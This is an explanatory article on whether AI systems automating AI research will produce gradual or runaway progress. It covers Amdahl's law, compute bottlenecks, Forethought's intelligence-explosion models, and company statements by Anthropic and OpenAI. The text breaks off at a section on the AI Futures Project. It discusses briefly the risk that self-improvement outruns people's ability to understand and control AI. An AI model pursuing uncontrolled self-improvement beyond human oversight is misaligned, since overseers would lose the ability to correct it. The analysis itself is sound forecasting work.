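# Bottleneck arguments for expecting automated AI research to stay gradual

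## How AI progress is made and what could hold it back

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. The leading AI companies already do this on a large scale, and it creates a feedback loop because each improvement in AI lets it do more of the research that leads to further improvements. Proponents of bottleneck arguments expect this loop to speed progress only moderately, because research also needs things that extra AI labor does not supply by itself: computing power to test ideas, time to train models, data, and new ideas, which get harder to find. Critics reply that enough capable AI systems will find ways around these shortages.

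The worry about the loop dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Most of the present debate is about whether that outcome is as certain as Good claimed.

### The inputs

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), gives the fullest recent account of how AI progress is made. It traces how each input feeds the next, starting with research and ending with a more capable model. Five inputs matter, and the growth figures below are the ones collected in the paper, though some rest on little evidence.

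| Input | What it does | Known growth |
|---|---|---|
| Research labor | People and AI agents think up ideas, write code and interpret results | Total staff at leading companies grew 2–3 times a year in 2023–2025 |
| Experiment compute | Chips test research ideas | The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year |
| Compute for running agents | Chips run the AI systems that do research work | Companies publish no spending figures |
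| Training compute | Chips train the model that the company will release | 4–5 times a year since 2010, with little data after 2024 |
| Data | Text, tasks and feedback from which the model learns | Almost no estimates of spending |

Research labor consists of quite different jobs. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described six: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) have taken over some of these jobs more than others. The November 2026 *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities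 and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so a company that wants more AI labor has to devote more computing power to it. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Experiments use more computing power than final training runs, at least on the evidence from 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development that year went to final training runs. The other 90 percent went to training that did not directly produce a public product. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is useless without researchers to come up with experiments worth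 running.

Labor and experiments together produce gains in algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Efficiency doubles when the same capability needs half the compute. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700. That is roughly 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. Estimates for current models vary a lot. Cunningham and colleagues list published figures from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year for methods across the whole of development.

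Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. If a company's methods become three times as efficient in a year and it also trains on four times as much compute, its effective compute rises twelvefold. Capability rises fairly regularly with effective compute, provided the data keep up. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. The slope that Cunningham and colleagues estimate implies a gain of about 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of effective compute. By comparison, two successive releases from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, are one point apart.

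The loop closes when the more capable model is used for AI research. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* distinguishes this software loop, in which AI improves training methods, synthetic data and everything else except the chips, from a loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. Revenue adds a further loop, since a company with better models can afford more computing power. Most of the argument concerns the software loop, which is the most likely to accelerate quickly because new algorithms can spread through a company in days, while factories and power plants take years to build.

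### Assistance, full automation and acceleration

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes much confusion. In a note for the evaluation group METR, two of the nine economists found that some people apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development. Others reserve it for fully autonomous development, and still others for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A company can therefore announce that recursive self-improvement has begun, and a skeptic can deny it, even if they agree on the facts.

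AI already assists with research. AISI calls this "AI R&D automation", a term that covers any growing delegation of the work, regardless of how much is left for people to do.

Full automation means that no human needs to intervene. Cunningham and colleagues more carefully define a related condition, "R&D automatability", as the point at which AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company could reach that point and still employ human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption.

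Self-sustaining acceleration is a statement about speed. It occurs when AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in human labor, compute or any other outside input. When the driver is better software on a fixed stock of chips, the usual name is a software intelligence explosion. (In the economists' own vocabulary an "intelligence explosion" is something stricter still, capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a property of equations more than a forecast.)

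Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, which is a gap in Good's argument. Each machine may well design a better one, but if each improvement takes more work than the last and the added ability does not make up for the added difficulty, improvements come more and more slowly. Self-sustaining acceleration does not strictly require full automation either, because the definition only requires human labor to stay constant, not to be zero. A fixed staff could achieve it if their AI tools improved fast enough, even while people still made the main decisions.

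### Amdahl's law

The simplest bottleneck argument is based on a rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines that split a calculation among many processors. The rule is that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part took.

In a research project that lasts 100 days, researchers might spend 60 days thinking, coding and reading results, and 40 waiting for training runs to finish. AI that makes the researchers ten times faster cuts the 60 days to 6. The runs still take 40, so the project takes 46 days and goes about 2.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast researchers would have to wait 40 days for the runs, so speeding up the researchers can't make the project more than 2.5 times faster (100 divided by 40). In general, the maximum speedup is one divided by the share of the original time that stays the same.

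The same arithmetic applies outside computing. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30 percent of what slows commercial aviation, where engineers must still build prototypes, run physical tests and convince regulators. Removing that 30 percent entirely would make the process about 1.4 times faster.

The law is correct as arithmetic, but people dispute whether the fixed share is really fixed. Very good researchers might choose better experiments, stop hopeless runs early, or learn from small models what used to take large ones, which would shorten the 40 days too. The example can also overstate the speedup, because it assumes that chips are available whenever a run is ready. At a company whose chips are always busy, faster researchers may only lengthen the queue.

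Economists describe the same dependence with elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others are held fixed. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which the elasticity is 0.55 for research labor and 0.45 for experiment compute. One percent more labor then speeds up software progress by 0.55 percent. Ten times the labor makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labor makes it about 12.6 times as fast.

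By contrast, speeding up the researchers a hundredfold in the 100-day project makes the project less than 2.5 times as fast. With a constant elasticity, extra labor always speeds up progress, though less than proportionally. Under Amdahl's law, the elasticity of labor falls toward zero as labor becomes plentiful, and the pace of progress hits a ceiling. The two models give similar results at small speedups, which is one reason experience so far has not settled which is right. That depends on how easily labor can substitute for experiment compute.

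### Why labor uplift exceeds acceleration

Reports of AI's effect on research often give a single multiple, such as "four times", without making clear what it measures. Labor uplift is how many times more research work people get done with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster overall AI capabilities improve than before. As long as computing power grows at its old rate, labor uplift is the larger number, usually by a wide margin.

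In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt proposes a way to define uplift, in response to the fourfold figure that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On one straightforward reading, a fourfold uplift means that the company values its AI's help as much as it would value having technical staff who could work four hours for every one, without burning out. This standard is demanding, because an engineer who produces four times as much code falls short of it if writing code was only part of the job.

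When AI multiplies research labor, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because it also depends on experiment compute and training compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from acceleration to labor uplift, starting with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put capabilities progress at the company at about twice its earlier pace. A simplified calculation in the other direction is easier to follow. Suppose AI raises research labor ninefold while experiment compute stays fixed. If the two matter equally, software progress speeds up by the square root of nine, which is three. If software normally accounts for half the growth in effective compute, and training compute accounts for the other half and keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress speeds up by the average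 of three and one, which is two.

Even double speed is hard to sustain, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner and the labor uplift must keep growing to compensate. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimates that the twofold acceleration would take a labor uplift of perhaps tenfold, but calls the figure very uncertain. Cotra pictures researchers living through ten days for every calendar day, rather than each becoming a team of ten, because ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done.

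A skeptic can point out that a huge uplift has produced only a modest acceleration. Someone who expects runaway progress can answer that even a modest acceleration is evidence of a very large change in how research gets done.

### What "gradual" can mean

Some people who expect automated research to stay gradual expect a capped speedup, in which progress becomes two or three times faster than before and goes no higher however good the AI researchers get, as with the 100-day project. The natural argument for this view is that compute for experiments is scarce. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) presented five researchers at leading companies with a scenario in which there was 900 times as much research labor, and the takeaway was that compute for experiments would likely still be a bottleneck.

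A second expectation is a spurt that fades, in which progress may for a time go much more than three times faster before the room for further gains runs out. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will improve some parts of model training more than others, and they expect this unevenness to cause such spurts. If a training run spends half its compute on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it cannot, perfecting the first process doubles efficiency, and then the gains stop. Some parts also have limits of their own. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. More broadly, a spurt should fade if ideas get harder to find, since progress then falls back toward the pace that growth in staff and chips can sustain. Still, the METR note does not treat the evidence for any particular reason to fade as overwhelming,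 and it does not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

"Gradual" can also mean only that there are no sudden jumps. Safety planners call a version of this approximate continuity, the premise that capabilities will not jump far without a large rise in inputs such as compute and research effort. Progress can be gradual in this sense and still be extremely fast. If AI labor multiplied research effort, a company might make ten years of progress in one, with each model only somewhat better than the last. The regular relation between effective compute and capability supports this kind of gradualness, but it doesn't limit how fast effective compute can grow.

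An argument that AI progress will be gradual in one sense may not show that it will be gradual in another. A shortage of compute for experiments could limit how much automation speeds up research, but a single experiment could still find a far better method and cause a sudden jump. Progress without jumps can also be very fast. And a burst of progress that eventually fades may first carry AI well past human ability, so the slowdown would come too late to give people time to prepare.

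## The case for moderate speedups

People who expect moderate speedups mostly accept that AI already makes researchers more productive. They doubt that adding AI labor will keep accelerating progress, because a shortage of any other input can hold back the whole process. Economists call inputs complements when having more of one makes the others more valuable, and when inputs are strong complements, the scarcest one limits the pace. This view has supporters inside AI companies and among their critics, but two of the best-known developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, moved away from it in 2026.

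### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the idea its best-known form in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In economics, the marginal return to an input such as labor, land or capital is how much more a business produces when it adds a little more of that input. In a passage excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Amodei proposed treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what runs short when intelligence is very high. The essay's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from hiring more pilots once it is "out of planes".

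A bottleneck can still allow a moderate speedup. Suppose an air force has 20 planes and 20 pilots, each flying eight hours a day, for a total of 160 flying hours a day. If it hires 40 more pilots, three can share each plane around the clock, and the total triples to 480 hours. Another thousand pilots would add nothing, because every plane is already in constant use. Clever automated researchers may likewise get more out of each chip until the number of chips sets the limit. How much automation can speed up research depends partly on how far AI companies are from that limit now.

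Amodei named five limits on what intelligence can do: experiments take time, some questions lack data, some systems are too complex to predict, people and their institutions move slowly, and the laws of physics can't be broken. He still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace.

In a footnote on self-improvement, Amodei wrote that powerful AI would probably help to create even more powerful AI, but that the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine" because of the same decreasing returns. He also expected AI to keep getting smarter quickly, and was most concerned with limits on what it could achieve in the rest of science. The essay is therefore weaker evidence for slow AI research than it may seem. A drug trial takes years however clever its designers are, while many AI experiments need only chips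 and a few hours or days. Amodei also expected intelligence to provide ways around the other factors over time, without ever removing them completely.

By September 2026, Amodei's emphasis had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He didn't quantify the speedup, but he warned that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, and he asked the industry to slow down. This doesn't directly contradict the 2024 essay, which was mostly about the world outside AI companies, but it is hard to reconcile with a footnote in the earlier essay saying that self-improvement would matter less than people imagine.

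*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Someone who expected natural bottlenecks to keep progress slow would have less reason to ask for legal limits. As its own first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this wait far too short to matter.

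### OpenAI and Sam Altman

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported steep growth in the company's internal use of agents, but cautioned that AI research is "a complex process with many potential bottlenecks", so overall progress would probably lag behind those figures. It gave two reasons. As automation spreads, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Compute also limits progress, and may do so more as other bottlenecks ease.

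For example, a researcher might spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and monitoring runs, and 10 hours deciding what to do next. If agents cut the 30 hours to 3, the same work takes 13 hours, a speedup of about three times. But deciding now takes 77 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. Doubling the speed of coding and monitoring would have saved 15 hours at the start, but now it would save only an hour and a half. A company's use of agents could therefore keep growing steeply while the benefit to research levels off.

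OpenAI did not put a number on the overall speedup, and its statement is compatible with a large one. In the same post, the company reported strong progress toward building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and warned that safety work might not keep pace. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development in November. The September statement is best read as a warning not to mistake busy agents for fast progress, which is a more limited claim than a forecast of gradual progress.

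The September post carried OpenAI's name rather than any author's, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in a separate post that day about the dangers of accelerating progress, in which he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has changed his position more clearly. In June 2025 he published a blog post called "The Gentle Singularity", whose title Fortune (2025) took as a sign that he expected a slow or fairly slow takeoff. The post was about researchers using AI as an aid, and mentioned scientists who said it made them two or three times more productive. These reports of labor uplift imply a much smaller acceleration. A threefold uplift makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast and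 overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, by the same simplified arithmetic that turns a ninefold uplift into double speed.

In an interview on February 20, 2026, Altman spoke of a "faster takeoff than I originally thought", which *Sam Altman: 'The World Is Not Prepared' for What's Coming in AI* singles out as unusually candid. By July, according to Fortune (2026), he was saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", though he maintained that this did not mean the end of the world. In September he told Axios (2026) to expect "much, much, much more capable models" soon. None of these remarks gives a rate of progress, and he made the last one when OpenAI was about to release a new model, so they are better evidence of a change in his outlook than of how fast AI is improving.

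### The slower futures in Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the fullest account from any company of how bottlenecks might work. Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote it for the company's in-house institute. It describes three possible futures: a stall, compounding gains with people still in charge, and full self-improvement.

In a stall, the steep growth in capabilities turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which rises quickly and then flattens. This could happen if more compute and data can't produce the judgment of a great researcher. Progress would then require a new idea as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models. Shortages of chips, electricity or grid connections could also cause a stall. Favaro and Clark consider a stall unlikely because every capability they can measure has so far followed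 the same curve without bending. That is fair evidence that a stall hasn't already begun, but the early part of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth, so it is little help in predicting when the curve might bend.

Favaro and Clark think the evidence points toward compounding gains, in which AI does much of the development while people choose the research directions and judge the results. They expect Amdahl's law to cap the pace. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck when engineers began producing far more code with the help of its model Claude. Staff also came up with more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change before it goes in. In a test on past changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, so AI has eased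 the review bottleneck but not removed it.

The speedup in this future may not be moderate. Favaro and Clark imagine 100-person companies doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people, which is a labor uplift of 100 to 1,000. If an AI company achieved that with a fixed amount of compute, software progress would be about 13 to 45 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, which uses an elasticity of 0.55 for labor. In the 100-day project, where 40 days of training runs stay fixed, the same uplift would make progress less than 2.5 times as fast. Whether such a company speeds up a little or enormously depends much more on how scarce compute is than on the continued role of people.

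Favaro and Clark's essay suggests that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of research work. If people still did 5 percent of the work and AI did the rest instantly, researchers could get through 20 times as much (100 divided by 5). Human judgment alone would therefore hold research to two or three times its old speed only if it took up far more of the work than Favaro and Clark think, or if AI did the rest badly without it.

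Under full self-improvement, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace depends on how much compute they have and how quickly they find more efficient methods. So even the fastest of the three futures has a bottleneck. Clark thinks this stage may be close. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he sees a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. That estimate is Clark's own. In the essay, Anthropic claims only that full self-improvement is possible and could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

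### Lambert's argument from friction

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 post in his newsletter Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff. He expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. By "lossy" he means that friction weakens the self-improvement loop, and that the losses get worse as a company adds more agents and compute. He expects this pattern to last a few years. He gives no multiple for the speedup, but his prediction allows for a lot of progress, including AI that could replace most remote workers.

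One source of friction is that agents are best at improving a single score, while a company needs a model that is good at many things at once. Lambert's example is autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets agents run experiments to lower a model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, Lambert says over 90 percent of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. Lambert also recalls the excitement about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of models, but it never changed Lambert's work as a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022.

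An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 gives some support to both sides. Agents worked on getting a weaker model to reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They also designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond what AutoML did. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is the kind of loss Lambert has in mind.

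Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher can gain a lot by giving three or four agents different parts of a problem. Few researchers can find useful work for 30 or 40 agents every day, and hardly anyone could find it for 300 or 400. Lambert expects the same trouble when models assign the tasks, and similar models tend to come up with similar solutions.

Suppose that a company's model can't solve half of the company's open problems, and that each copy of the model has a one in ten chance of solving any of the others. Ten copies working independently would solve about 65 percent of the solvable problems, and 50 copies would solve more than 99 percent. Another 10,000 copies would add almost nothing, but a better model could solve more of the problems. This is a good argument that running more copies of one model can't produce runaway acceleration by itself, but it is less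 convincing when each model helps to build a better one.

The last friction Lambert describes is organizational. Company leaders decide which projects get chips, and Lambert doubts they will give agents billions of dollars' worth of compute to run all of model development. Lambert says this slows progress only slightly.

Lambert's main disagreement with Anthropic's Favaro and Clark is about what kind of ideas progress requires. Lambert expects AI to be very good at hill climbing, which means making one small improvement after another, but worries that it will not produce the paradigm shifts that new kinds of AI need. Favaro and Clark answer that such shifts come years apart anyway, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If they are right, AI could speed up most of the work for years before the lack of a big idea became a serious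 problem.

Evidence since March counts somewhat against Lambert's forecast of linear progress, because METR put Anthropic's progress in October at about twice its earlier pace. However, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the estimate covers "well specified tasks", the tasks on which Lambert would expect agents to improve fastest. A single doubling is also consistent with a speedup that is still approaching a cap.

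### Compute, adoption and harder problems

Ege Erdil and other researchers at Epoch AI have argued that software progress requires more and more compute. A method that helps a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers need bigger experiments as models grow. Compute and the number of researchers have grown together, so nobody has seen what happens when research labor grows a hundredfold and compute stays the same. It would be a mistake to credit labor alone for progress that also depended on compute.

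In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions take a long time to adapt to new inventions. We can infer little from this about how fast AI research can go. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, since they think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from putting AI to use. This is less reassuring to someone who fears what a very capable system might do inside the company that built it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a related view held by some observers, who regard the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

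Of the skeptics, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam comes closest to giving a number. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His main argument is that each advance makes the next one harder, so keeping up even the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. He remained skeptical in November, when he argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks than popular forecasts imply.

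Noah Smith, who published the September essay on his blog Noahpinion, is agnostic about Naam's conclusion and doubts that it matters much in practice. Smith expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most areas soon, with or without an intelligence explosion. Naam argues against progress that feeds on itself, so a reader can accept the whole argument and still worry about how capable AI will be by 2040.

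### Which shortages would last

These arguments all depend on some input staying scarce, and AI could supply more of some inputs more easily than others. AI already does some of the code review that held Anthropic back, and better models might also acquire the research judgment that Lambert thinks they lack. Chips are harder to supply because a software company can't produce more of them through research, although it can learn to waste fewer. New ideas will keep getting harder to find, and faster research means reaching the harder ones sooner. A forecast of moderate speedups is therefore safer if it relies on compute or on the difficulty of new ideas than if it relies on jobs that people currently do better than AI.

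The forecasts are also hard to test because almost none of them specify how large a moderate speedup would be. OpenAI's statement that progress will lag behind its use of agents would be true whether progress became twice or ten times as fast. Lambert's "more linear than exponential" gives no slope for the line.

Amodei and Altman know far more about what is happening inside their companies than Lambert or Naam do. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on limited public evidence. But both executives benefit when people believe their technology is advancing quickly, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings. Amodei's plea for a slower pace is harder to explain as salesmanship, since it invites rules that would bind Anthropic too. Amodei and Altman's change of mind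 is some evidence that the bottlenecks are looser than they looked in 2024, but it doesn't show how much looser.

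## The case for runaway acceleration

People who expect runaway acceleration mostly accept that chips are scarce and that AI can't quickly make more of them. Their argument is about how much better AI could become on the chips companies already own. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote the standard version, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine that AI has just become able to do every part of AI research, hold the number of chips fixed, and ask whether better software alone could keep progress speeding up. They think this is "at least decently likely", but are not confident either way.

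### From one model to a large workforce

Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. When training ends, the company can use the same chips to run copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

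Rough arithmetic shows where such numbers come from. Suppose a model learns from 15 trillion words in 100 days, and that learning from a word takes three times as much computation as producing one, a common rule of thumb. In another 100 days the same chips could produce 45 trillion words, or about 5 million a second. If each copy of the model produces ten words a second, the chips could run about 500,000 copies at once.

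The first AI systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But every gain in efficiency reduces that time, so the same chips can do more research. Eth and Davidson therefore expect that soon after full automation, AI will supply many times more research labor than people do. They estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that the doubling time might shorten to a month or two.

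### When each improvement comes sooner than the last

A larger workforce gives research a one-time increase in speed. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to add enough research labor that the next one arrives sooner, even though later improvements are harder to find. Eth and Davidson explain this with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. When the researchers have written enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

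Suppose one AI researcher writes two papers in two months, and this work doubles the number of AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would take eight months in total. Unlimited improvement in eight months is impossible, so progress would have to slow at some point, but perhaps only after enormous gains.

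Ideas get harder to find whether progress accelerates or fades. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. The return to research measures this by dividing growth in algorithmic efficiency by growth in total research effort. Progress accelerates if the return is above one and fades if it is below one. Eth and Davidson's best guess from past data was between 1 and 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware, so the adjusted range allows for either outcome.

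Software could improve very quickly for a year even if the return is below one. If the first doubling takes a month and the return is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would then improve 32-fold in about ten months, which Eth and Davidson compare to a year of recent AI progress from software and hardware combined. With a return of 3, the next three doublings after the first month would take 19 days, 12 days and less than 8 days.

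Eth and Davidson assume only ordinary improvements that arrive faster and faster, not a sudden jump in capabilities. They see no reason for progress to stop just above human ability, since humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. Compute for experiments is scarce and training a model takes months, but they reply that more efficient software reduces the compute needed for both.

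### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), simulates the period after full automation. It assumes that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Forethought also asked five researchers at leading companies about this 900-fold increase in labor. In the simulation, compute stays fixed and nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe.

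The case for runaway acceleration starts with an estimate of how much software progress initially speeds up. Forethought's formula gives labor and experiment compute equal importance, so thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by the square root of 30, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by only 2.8, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Together the two make software progress about 15 times as fast. Forethought used a more cautious range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easiest improvements.

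The return to research starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falls toward zero as software approaches the best that fixed hardware allows. Forethought placed that limit between a million and 10 quadrillion times the efficiency of the first fully automated researchers. It estimated this by comparing AI with people, who learn with perhaps a ten-thousandth of the computation, and guessing how far a better-designed learner with better data could surpass a person. This limit is the weakest estimate in the simulation. The largest recorded gain for GPT-2, a factor of 700 in seven years, is less than a thousandth of the low end of that range.

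Forethought repeatedly drew values from these ranges and counted how often several years of AI progress fit into a short period. It attributed half of recent progress to software, so with compute fixed, three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software progress. The right-hand column of the table shows the chance of this happening if software progress jumped to a new pace after automation and stayed there.

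| Progress and period | Simulation | Constant pace after the first jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Fitting six years of software progress into one year takes a sixfold speedup. Forethought assumes an initial speedup of between 2 and 32 times, with each doubling in that range equally likely, which gives a 60 percent chance of at least sixfold. The simulation gives almost the same probability, so the one-year figures depend on the size of the initial speedup and very little on whether progress feeds on itself. Feedback matters much more over four months, where it doubles the chance of getting three years of progress and is the only way to get ten.

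A skeptic could therefore challenge the one-year figures more effectively by showing that 900 times the labor would speed up software progress only two or three times. Showing only that the return to research is slightly below one isn't enough to dismiss them. Such a small speedup is unlikely under Forethought's formula because Forethought assumes that labor can always make up for missing compute, though less and less efficiently. Economists use a substitution parameter, ρ, to describe how well one input can replace another. Forethought sets ρ at zero, but if it is below zero, scarce compute caps the speedup, as it does in the 100-day project.

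Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers. It concludes that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new kind of AI. It also points out that holding compute fixed is conservative, because companies would probably keep buying chips.

### The loop through the economy

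Even if software alone can't sustain the acceleration, more capable AI can earn money that pays for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth keeps accelerating if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

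Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of each feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, then add up the loops. Under their rule, acceleration sustains itself only if the total exceeds one, meaning that a one percent improvement in algorithms makes new improvements arrive more than one percent faster.

Suppose that better algorithms directly make further improvements easier, with a strength of 0.4, and that the smarter AI they produce adds another 0.4. The total is 0.8, so progress fades. Now suppose that one percent better algorithms also bring in 0.5 percent more revenue, that the company spends all of it on chips, and that one percent more chips speeds up improvements by 0.5 percent. Chips are then no longer an outside input, because revenue from AI pays for them. This third loop has a strength of 0.25 (0.5 times 0.5) and raises the total to 1.05, which is enough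 to sustain an acceleration that the software loops couldn't sustain alone.

Davidson and Halperin's team ran a simple simulation of an economy in which AI had automated all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years, which suggests that the feedback loops were strong enough to cause runaway growth but doesn't predict when it would happen. Bottlenecks didn't change this result as long as automation spread to new tasks quickly enough. That condition is demanding because it requires businesses to adopt AI quickly, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

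The economic loop is also slower, because it depends on building factories and power plants. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops outside software may take five to 20 years rather than a few months. That would give governments much more time to respond, but a shortage of chips would then have only postponed the acceleration.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each ECI point raised research productivity by about 9 percent, when 15 percent was needed to sustain an acceleration. They also thought this feedback from AI to research was getting stronger.

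### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. One of the scenario's main milestones is the superhuman AI researcher, which AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* describes as AI that matches the best human at AI research, works faster, and is cheap enough for a company to run many copies.

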